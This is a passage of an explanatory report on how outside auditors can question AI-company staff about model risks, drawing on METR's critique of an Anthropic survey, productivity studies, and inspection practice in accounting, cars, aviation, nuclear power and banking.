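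METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR considered meaningful evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the Risk Report.

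Readers of the two public documents could not have found most of these faults, because Anthropic published neither the form's title nor its answer options. METR saw the faults because Anthropic sent it the list of questions. An auditor who receives the results of a staff survey should therefore ask for the blank form, the first answers and the full record of any follow-up.

### The key question rewritten

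METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long. It suggested tracking evidence that does not depend on opinion, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research.

The following version makes these repairs and adds a question about partial automation. It would have a neutral title, such as "Your experience with Opus 4.6".

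1. How many hours have you used Opus 4.6, for what work, and with which tools?
2. Think of an entry-level researcher in your area. Which of the tasks they did last month could the model have done without help, and which could it not have done?
3. Suppose that your team spends three months making modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it could then do all of this person's work equally well, with no more supervision than they get?
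4. What is the probability that it could do everything except choose what to research?
5. What have you seen that most affected your answers? If you can't judge, please write "don't know".

The second question comes before the percentages so that all respondents have a specific job in mind. This might have prevented some of the confusion among the five employees who were thinking of different thresholds. The third question includes the word "modest", so the summary would have to include it too.

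Suppose 14 people answer the third question with 2% and two answer 45%. All 16 would have ticked "unlikely" on the original form, but on this one the average is about 7%, and the auditor can see that two people think the chance is nearly even. Those two may have misunderstood the question, or may work in the one area where the model is already very good. The auditor should interview both, along with a few of the 14, and ask them all the same questions. The published summary should give the first and revised answers separately.

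A percentage given by staff is still an opinion, and few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. But the question has a three-month deadline, so the company could later compare the forecasts with what the model could do by that date. If staff gave a few dozen outcomes a 2% chance and several of them happened, an auditor would know not to rely on their next forecast.

### What developers believe about their own speed

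METR's doubts about staff judgement came partly from a randomised trial it ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) reports that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

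The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025 and does not indicate how current tools affect speed. The mistaken belief is more relevant to auditors because these people were experts describing work they had just done and timed, and they had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with a small slowdown. METR considers these speedup estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others did unrelated work while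 an AI agent was running and could not say how long the task had taken.

Controlled measurement has therefore become harder as the tools have improved, and much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

| People and date | Method | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 METR staff, January 2026 | Estimate from transcripts of their work with a coding agent | 1.5 to 13 times faster on those tasks |
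| 16 Anthropic staff, early 2026 | Survey about Opus 4.6 | Median productivity 2 times higher, with answers from 1.3 to 8 times |
| 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | METR survey | Median speed 3 times higher; median value of work 1.4 to 2 times higher |

These figures measure different things, so an auditor cannot compare them directly. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats even its transcript-based figures as a soft upper bound on the true benefit, because finishing certain tasks ten times faster does not mean people create ten times as much value.

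METR (2026), which surveyed the 349 workers, gives an example of how this happens. Suppose someone spends 10% of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the usual speed. The week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the person can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9. But they would never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little to the project. An auditor who wants to know whether AI is speeding up research should therefore ask about the value of the work as well as the time it took.

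METR asked about value in three ways, and two questions that should have produced matching answers did not. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, close to what developers in the first trial had believed about themselves in that period, so hindsight apparently did not make people more sceptical. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less.

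The sample was not typical either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. An auditor can repeat this check inside a company, where much more of the output is available. METR recommends that AI companies survey managers and people who study productivity, who may give better-grounded answers than individual engineers. Managers would know more about what the work was worth, although some will have promised their superiors that AI would make the team faster.

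If Anthropic's staff also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, the doubts they expressed in the Opus 4.6 survey are more convincing, because they had them despite that tendency. But the survey's framing pushed in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured either effect on this group. Overestimating one's own speed also differs from overestimating a model's ability to replace a colleague. For these reasons, an auditor cannot correct what staff report by subtracting 39 points.

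### What a company discloses on a public questionnaire

Some outside groups send questionnaires to the company as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, uses one when it grades AI developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, and a panel of independent experts considers the answers. Companies may skip questions and share the form among colleagues. The institute asks them not to include confidential information because it plans to publish every response in full.

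These terms limit what a questionnaire can reveal, because a company has little reason to admit a weakness to people grading it in public. When METR questioned four companies for its trial assessment, they could give it non-public information that it did not have to publish.

Two of Anthropic's answers show how little a formal question can produce. The institute asked whether the company had a whistleblowing policy for staff who work on its most capable AI, and whether the public could read it. Anthropic referred to a section of its website and said it expected to share more in the near future. The institute also asked which outside organisations had tested the company's best model before release, and which risks each had covered. Anthropic referred it to its system cards and the same website. In both comments, Anthropic directed the graders to sources but gave no details they could not have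 found without asking.

Multiple-choice questions can commit a company to a more definite answer. One such question is whether employment or severance agreements contain clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. The company can answer that it has no such clauses, that its clauses restrict only public disclosure, that it has a written policy never to enforce them against safety disclosures, or that it enforces them. Its answer is a public statement that its employees can recognise as true or false.

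The form also handles some refusals well. The whistleblowing policy question offers "Prefer not to answer" and "No policy" as separate options, so readers can distinguish a company that declines to answer from one that has no policy. Elsewhere, a company can leave a question blank if answering would be "difficult/inconvenient", so a blank could mean that the company declined, had nothing to describe, or didn't have time. Requiring a reason for each blank would make the gaps more informative and add little work for the company. The institute keeps the same questions from one edition to the next, so readers can also notice when a company stops answering one.

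### What researchers say when an outsider interviews them

Employees can be more forthcoming in conversation when they speak for themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking what might happen if AI took over AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, and most of the others were academics. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

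The interviewers promised participants anonymity and identified them only by a general description of their job. Participants spoke for themselves, not their employers, and could skip any question and review their quotations before publication. The interviewers defined unfamiliar terms when they first came up, so participants were less likely to misunderstand the questions.

On these terms, people spoke freely about risks. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent dangers from AI. All participants from leading companies described regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. Another contrasted this with universities, where people feared losing funding over such talk. Several participants thought that companies would keep their best research models to themselves,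 partly to avoid helping competitors.

These answers are useful evidence about the culture of these companies and what their researchers expect, but weaker evidence about whether the same people would disclose a fault in a particular model. None of the 14 core questions asked for facts about an employer's unreleased systems. The closest asked whether colleagues talked about automated research and whether they were worried or excited. An engineer can answer that without revealing a trade secret or admitting a mistake, but answering an auditor's question about training on the chain of thought could require both.

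The people who agreed to talk may also have been unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 took part (about 14%), ten of whom were found through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Those who declined may have been busy, uninterested or worried about their employer's reaction. An auditor with a company's consent can choose whom to invite and might get more of them to accept, but would have to consider whether those people felt free to refuse.

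Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those in academia more often expected major obstacles. Participants also said their colleagues generally agreed with them. An auditor who wants to test a company's shared outlook should therefore also interview former employees and outside specialists.

Converting interviews into counts adds further uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for their own use. In the results section, 10 of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal rather than release them. The two counts may reflect slightly different questions. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts, so nobody measured how often a second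 person would classify the answers the same way. An auditor who reports that "most staff" hold some view should have two people classify the answers separately and publish the exact question next to the count.

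## How inspectors in other industries use and check insiders' answers

Anthropic based its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a staff survey. The accounting profession explicitly forbids auditors of listed companies from basing a conclusion on staff answers alone. Regulators of cars, aircraft, reactors and banks also question insiders, with mixed success.

### The audit rule on inquiry

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits. Its standard *AS 1105* defines inquiry as seeking information from knowledgeable people inside or outside the company, through anything from a formal letter to an informal conversation. Auditors may question people throughout an audit, but inquiry of company staff, "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to show that a control works. A control is a procedure that prevents or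 catches errors, such as a second signature on large payments. Inquiry of staff alone is also not enough to make the risk of missing a serious error in the accounts acceptably low.

The international standard, ISA 500, takes the same position. India's version, SA 500, as quoted by TaxGuru, adds that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but inquiry alone ordinarily cannot show that there is none. This matches the earlier point that admissions are stronger evidence than denials. SA 500 also treats a refusal as evidence, such as managers declining to sign a statement the auditor requested.

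The PCAOB's general ranking of evidence helps explain the rule. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. An employee's answer is both internal and indirect, so it is weaker on both measures. The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Similarly, interviewing more engineers cannot correct an error they all share.

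Auditors therefore combine inquiry with other procedures. The table lists those in AS 1105 and, for each, a hypothetical way to check a developer's claim that no grader received the chain of thought.

| Procedure | In an audit of accounts | In an audit of the claim about graders |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the contract behind a sale | Read each grader's settings and their history |
| Observation | Watch staff count the stock | Watch an engineer review a new grader |
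| Confirmation | Ask a customer in writing what it owes | Ask an outside supplier of training environments what its graders read |
| Recalculation | Add up the ledger again | Recompute the developer's statistics from the logs |
| Reperformance | Carry out a control independently | Repeat the review of a grader without the developer's help |
| Analytical procedures | Compare sales with deliveries | Compare the length of graders' inputs with the length of final answers |

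Some of the detailed rules would also help an AI auditor. When a company produces information for an audit, the auditor should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. An auditor who receives a list of graders would therefore have to check that none is missing. Auditors may pick out suspicious items to examine, but they need a proper sample to draw conclusions about the rest.

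If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor has to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. When Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure, an auditor following this rule would have asked whether the same misunderstanding had affected the company's other answers.

Auditors do not always follow the rule. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, lists "only performing inquiries" among inadequate responses to the risk of fraud. The additional procedures have limits too. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which paid its auditor about $27 million for consulting and $25 million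 for auditing. An auditor that could lose such large fees may be slow to doubt a client's answers, even when the standards require additional procedures.

### Auditors who hold back their questions

Even an honest client can't answer a question that the auditor doesn't ask. IFAC's *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors* describes an experiment that Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield published in 2013. People in their early twenties do much of the routine work of an audit, and they have to question senior managers. In a preliminary survey, all the junior auditors reported having been in a meeting where the client seemed annoyed by the interruption.

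The participants in the experiment were graduate students who had worked in public accounting for at least one busy season. They had to resolve differences between a company's records and what its customers said they owed. An accounting professional played the company's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts, who had information the participants might need. The participants could choose whether to ask for it.

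When the controller was similar to participants in age and experience, 83% of them went to ask questions in person, compared with only 35% when the controller was older and more experienced. In a third version, the controller also tried to intimidate them, for example by saying the matter was very simple, but this made no further difference. Participants who did not ask collected less evidence and reached poorer conclusions. They also tended to write up their work so vaguely that a reviewer would have had trouble noticing that anything was missing.

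Email made participants more likely to ask the more senior controller for additional evidence, and 69% of those who could send their questions in writing did so. But email loses some of the context of a conversation and gives the respondent time to polish the reply.

AI engineers are often young, so the age gap may be smaller in an AI audit, but the knowledge gap could be larger. An outsider who has never run a large training job may not want to ask an engineer what a "transcript" contains. The experiment cannot show which gap matters more, because the senior controller was older, more experienced and more knowledgeable. As precautions, auditors can send the basic questions in writing first, pair a junior interviewer with a senior one, and list the questions they decided not to ask, with their reasons, so that a reviewer can see gaps that vague notes would hide.

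### What executives decline to answer

Listed companies in the United States hold conference calls about their results, in which financial analysts question senior managers. These calls provide far more data than any audit interview. In *Non-answers during Conference Calls* (2019; journal version 2021), Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina measured how often managers explicitly fail to answer.

The method is described in most detail in the 2019 draft. Gow and colleagues took a random sample of 1,796 responses and had two online workers read each one. Research assistants settled the disagreements. The workers sorted non-answers into three types:

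- refusals, such as "we do not disclose those numbers";
- statements that the speaker is unable to answer, such as "I do not know";
- offers to discuss the matter after the call.

The researchers then used 1,296 of the responses to write search patterns for phrases that mark a non-answer, and tested the patterns on the other 500. The patterns found 79% of the non-answers and classified 89% of all responses correctly, but only 59% of the responses they flagged were non-answers. When the researchers applied them to about two million questions and responses from 2002 to 2015, they flagged about 11%, a rate that was stable over time and similar across industries.

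The 11% is therefore a rough figure, and it leaves out most of the evasive answers that would worry an auditor. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) explains that the program cannot recognise a reply about something completely different. It also describes a journalist asking a Delta Air Lines finance chief how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for refusing to wear masks. He replied, "Not a huge number, but a number." A program that looks for set phrases could easily count that as an answer.

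Managers were more likely to give a non-answer when the question was negative in tone, complicated, uncertain, or asked for more detail. They also gave more non-answers to questions about the company's performance, though less so when the news was good, and to questions about proprietary information, especially where competition was intense. A question to an AI developer about a flaw in its training methods could have all of these features.

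Analysts may ask harsh questions when a company is in trouble, so the results do not prove that a friendlier question would have got an answer. An auditor can easily keep a neutral tone and ask one thing at a time, but still has to ask for any detail they need.

A company's openness also seems to depend on what it wants from its listeners. Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker report in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* that firms were generally more forthcoming before they raised money, but less willing to answer questions about future performance, where answers could expose them to lawsuits. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008 and money became scarce, firms in financial distress gave fewer non-answers. An AI developer that needs an auditor's approval may likewise become more open, except on subjects where its answers could be used against it in court.

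Earlier research also suggests personal motives for not answering. *Does Silence Speak?* (2010) found that one of the best predictors of unanswered questions was how strongly the chief executive's rewards depended on the share price. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in their employer, so auditors should not assume that only executives have a financial reason to keep quiet.

Investors do penalise evasion. Wöbbeking reports in *Analysis of earnings calls* that, in a study of 1.2 million answers, companies' share prices fell shortly after managers dodged questions or gave muddled replies. Unlike the overly trusting receivers in the laboratory game described earlier, professional investors hear many calls and soon find out how companies perform.

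### Volkswagen: explanations that the measurements contradicted

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test, which takes place in a laboratory. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured two Volkswagens and a BMW on the road for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the measuring equipment was probably not at fault.

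The results came out in May 2014, and California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December it announced a recall of about 500,000 cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars, found only a small improvement, and broadened its tests to look for the cause. None of the company's explanations fitted the measurements. The two agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until they had an adequate explanation.

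Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to a statement of facts. According to that statement, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with the California regulator on 19 August 2015. One employee disobeyed and told the regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test stand and on the road. Two weeks later, the company formally admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and fully controlled emissions only during the test.

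Questioning the company had failed for more than a year. The false explanations delayed the regulators, who had to spend months testing the cars again. But each explanation implied something they could check. If a software fault had caused the emissions, for example, the repair should have reduced them. An auditor who receives an innocent explanation can likewise ask what else would be true if it were correct.

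The road tests could show that something was wrong, but not whether it was a defect or a deception. The employee's brief admission settled the question. But he made it only after the measurements had ruled out the company's explanations and Volkswagen risked losing its sales of new diesel models, so the case is weak evidence that an interview in 2013 would have produced the same admission.

It does suggest that auditors should meet employees often enough to give one of them a chance to speak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees, who could also read some of their employer's claims in confidence. It distinguishes whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, from people who reveal one by accident in an interview.

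About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents as the company prepared to admit what it had done. Auditors should therefore obtain copies of the relevant logs before asking questions that would reveal what they suspect.

### Boeing: an answer that went out of date

According to Brundage and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing to certify 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees served as "Authorized Representatives", who were supposed to act in the FAA's interest while Boeing paid their salaries. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. These figures suggest that many would have found it hard to give the FAA an answer that was unwelcome to management, though they don't show how often anyone gave a wrong answer.

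The best-documented failure concerned flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and accepted a statement of facts about MCAS. The statement concerns the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training.

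In 2015, Boeing told this group that MCAS would operate only in an unusual manoeuvre at high speed. The company later extended MCAS to low speeds, such as near take-off and landing. In November 2016, one of its technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. According to the statement, the two then knew that the group's information was wrong and did not correct it. The group removed MCAS from its final report in July 2017, so pilot manuals and training did not cover it. MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

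Prosecutors charged the first pilot, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing's statement was an agreement between the company and prosecutors, so it did not bind Forkner or the jury. The acquittal means the prosecution did not prove criminal fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, but it does not show that the FAA group had accurate information, since nobody disputes that MCAS had changed.

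An auditor can learn from this case without deciding who was to blame. The original description seems to have been honest and became false when engineers changed the software, so judging the pilots' sincerity in 2015 would not have helped. The FAA group could have asked again before it finished its report, or questioned the engineers who were changing the software. It could also have asked its colleagues in the part of the FAA that assessed whether the aircraft was fit to fly. According to the statement of facts, other Boeing employees had told that part of the FAA that MCAS now did more, which would have exposed the error in the group's files.

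AI systems change faster than aircraft, so an auditor should date every important answer, ask what changes would make it untrue, and require the developer to report any that occur. Before publishing, the auditor can check the answer with the engineers again and compare it with the latest configuration. Auditors who examine the same developer would also benefit from comparing what it has told each of them.

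### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own resident inspectors at the plants it regulates. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had them.

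NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), the current guidance on inspectors' routine work, treats conversation as one source among many. Inspectors discuss the state of the plant with control room operators when they are available, and attend meetings such as shift handovers. Several times a week, they read the control room logs and other records, then check whether the logs agree with what they saw on the instruments. An inspector may also accompany an operator on rounds to learn about defects and improvised fixes that nobody has written down.

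These activities, which do not include formal inspections, take an average of 754 hours a year at a site with one reactor, or about 14 hours a week, and 1,114 hours a year at a site with three. Under the guidance, an inspector who expects to spend more than about half an hour gathering information on one issue should switch to the relevant inspection procedure. Inspectors therefore use casual questions to find problems and a more rigorous method to evaluate them.

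Every plant must record the problems its staff find. Resident inspectors screen each new entry, and NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) instructs inspectors to compare the problems they find with those the company has recorded. This puts into practice a version of the check suggested earlier for AI safeguards, in which staff list the weaknesses they know of before testing begins.

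The NRC also recognises that if one department reports no problems, its staff may be setting too high a threshold for reporting. Inspectors may examine whether employees fear retaliation for raising safety concerns, which affects how much weight an absence of complaints deserves. A team carries out a broader inspection every three years, and for some problems it looks back at least five years to find slow trends.

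### Bank examiners

Federal law allows examiners of American national banks to look into all of a bank's affairs and to question any of its officers and agents under oath. A full examination normally takes place at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, examiners work on site throughout the year.

Bank examiners usually check answers against the underlying files. If a loan officer says that a borrower is sound, the examiner can read the borrower's accounts and payment history and grade the loan independently. If examiners repeatedly grade loans lower than the bank does, they learn something about the bank's judgement as well as about those loans. An AI auditor could use the transcripts to re-rate a sample of incidents that the developer rated as minor.

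Charnock and colleagues describe some practical arrangements. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the inspected bank must provide a lockable office, and inspectors can read the relevant computer systems but not alter them. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The wait makes them less tempted to accept a weak answer from a possible future employer.

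### What carries over to AI companies

The financial audit rule applies to AI almost unchanged, because uncorroborated answers are weak evidence there too. An AI auditor could adopt it now by basing no positive conclusion about a model or safeguard on interviews alone. If the developer refused access to anything else, the auditor would report what staff said and state that nobody has verified it.

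Keeping inspectors on site continuously also seems worth copying. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government place auditors inside AI companies, as it does with nuclear inspectors. Someone who sees the same engineers every week learns whom to ask and notices when an account changes. But auditors may grow too friendly with the staff, and an AI company can rebuild its internal systems much faster than a nuclear plant can change its own.

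Inspectors in other industries can also check an answer against settled standards. Accounting rules determine when a company may record a sale, and a reactor's licence sets limits on how it may operate. An AI auditor who asks whether there was "significant" training pressure on the chain of thought has no agreed unit or limit. Brundage and colleagues note that even the criteria for passing a model test are often implicit and differ between organisations. Two honest engineers could therefore give opposite answers about the same training run. Until standards exist, the auditor has to define each term in the question and ask for the facts behind the answer, such as how many graders received the reasoning and for how many days.

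A false answer to a government inspector can also have legal consequences. Information that a nuclear operator gives the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects, and lying to a federal official about a material matter is a crime. Private evaluators working under contract usually have much less legal backing for their questions, although the law on questioning AI companies is changing.

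In the earlier example with invented numbers, 25% of staff would deny a real event because they had never heard of it, and another 15% would conceal it. If the threat of prosecution for lying halved the number who conceal it, one denial would lower the auditor's suspicion from 20% to about 8%, instead of about 9%. A duty to be accurate could do more than a penalty for lying, because it gives people who don't know the answer a reason to find out before they reply.

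Regulators can also withhold something the company needs, such as the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 diesels. An outside evaluator of an AI company can publish a critical report, but the company may have the right to redact it and can decline to invite the evaluator back.

NRC inspectors can compare their own findings with a plant's records because plant staff record even small problems. AI developers could keep similar records. If a developer's engineers logged every grader that behaved unexpectedly and every alert that turned out to matter, an auditor could read the log before the interviews and ask about particular entries. The auditor could also ask a team with no entries whether it had found no problems or had not been looking.

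## Whether staff are free to answer auditors

An engineer may know which graders received the model's chain of thought and understand the auditor's question, but still give only part of the answer because the rest could get them into trouble. An AI auditor usually has only a contract with the developer, not the legal powers of a bank examiner or nuclear inspector, and the engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids a full answer.

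### Why knowledgeable staff hold back

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety policy. They expect some employees to withhold or alter information, for psychological, organisational and legal reasons.

Employees may hold back for psychological reasons, including fear of retaliation from managers or colleagues. They may also believe that speaking up won't change anything. For example, an engineer who reported a faulty grader and saw nothing happen has little reason to describe it again to an auditor. The auditor might overcome this doubt by explaining what they do with such reports, but offering anonymity would not.

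Pay and loyalty are the main organisational reasons staff may not answer auditors freely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. At an AI company, a successful release can make everybody's shares more valuable, so an engineer who reveals a problem may cost their colleagues money too. A company can also use shares to silence people who have left. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

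Both the company and its employees have legal reasons to limit what they tell auditors. A review showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court, so its lawyers may advise staff to keep answers short. Those lawyers represent the company and do not have to protect its employees. Employees may also worry that answering an outside reviewer would breach their confidentiality agreements, and those who are unsure what the agreements allow will probably say less.

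A manager in the room makes this worse, because an engineer who contradicts the company's written answer would do so in front of someone who influences their pay. Even if the interview is private, the company may work out what the engineer said. To control costs and protect secrets, Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison for the review and log which files the reviewers read. These precautions are sensible, but they also show the company whom the auditor met and which files the auditor opened next. If an auditor interviews one engineer and requests an obscure configuration file an hour later, the company can easily guess who mentioned it. The auditor can make guessing harder by interviewing several people before requesting any files, and then requesting the files in batches.

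The table lists possible remedies, most of them from Homewood and colleagues, and a problem that each leaves unsolved.

| Reason for holding back | Possible remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers | In a small team, the content of an answer can identify the speaker |
| Belief that nothing will change | Telling respondents what happened to their concern | The company may still do nothing |
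| Pay, shares and loyalty | Bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches | Staff may hide a breach to keep the bonus |
| Confidentiality agreements | A clear explanation of what they allow | Staff may not trust the explanation |
| Risk of lawsuits against the company | A review by a law firm, whose communications may be legally privileged | The findings may be harder to publish |

Some employees find it easier to talk to an outsider. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

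### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI first said that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information and had gone outside established procedures. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

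The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

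OpenAI disputed this on 9 October, saying that its investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "significant breach of trust", while the researchers regarded working with outside groups as part of their roles.

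Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an auditor can still break a rule about how to share information, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rule, the material the researchers shared, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff.

### The effect on other employees

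The three researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They had reason to know the culture well, but they were also in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. In mid-November, OpenAI announced new agreements with METR and three other assessors. This shows that management was still willing to work with auditors, but not whether engineers had become more guarded.

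The lack of detail could discourage staff from answering auditors even if OpenAI's account is correct. The company hasn't publicly explained which action broke which rule, so a cautious engineer who knows only its public statements can't tell which answers are safe. The engineer may ask for clearance before each reply, which would reveal the auditor's questions to the company and let it influence the answers.

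In the earlier invented example, 15% of staff would conceal a real event. If fear of dismissal doubled that share to 30%, one denial would lower the auditor's suspicion from 20% to about 12%, instead of to about 9%.

An anonymous survey could help auditors estimate how common such fear is. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has announced one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up, which channels they could use, and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the announcement gives no results.

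The survey also shows how hard it is to survey frightened employees. AIWI advises them to answer on a personal device and a private network. Because respondents are anonymous, it has to check indirectly that they work at these companies, such as by asking about trivial details that only an insider would know. It promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which a nervous employee may notice. The most frightened employees may not take part, so the results could understate the problem, but people with a grievance may be especially keen to respond.

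### The access agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes about Claude's safety.

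Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that study the inner workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has a set scope. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can do as much harm as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. A narrow scope can also stop an assessor from following up on what staff say, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

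The public terms are clearer about publication than about interviews. An assessor who works in the same office can easily start a conversation, but employee-like access doesn't necessarily let them require an answer, since ordinary employees can't require one from their colleagues. Such access also doesn't settle whether an assessor can insist on seeing an engineer alone. In 2025, Anthropic let METR contact employees privately, which is the right precedent. Privacy also depends on the equipment, since an engineer who messages an assessor over the company's systems should assume that the company could read the message.

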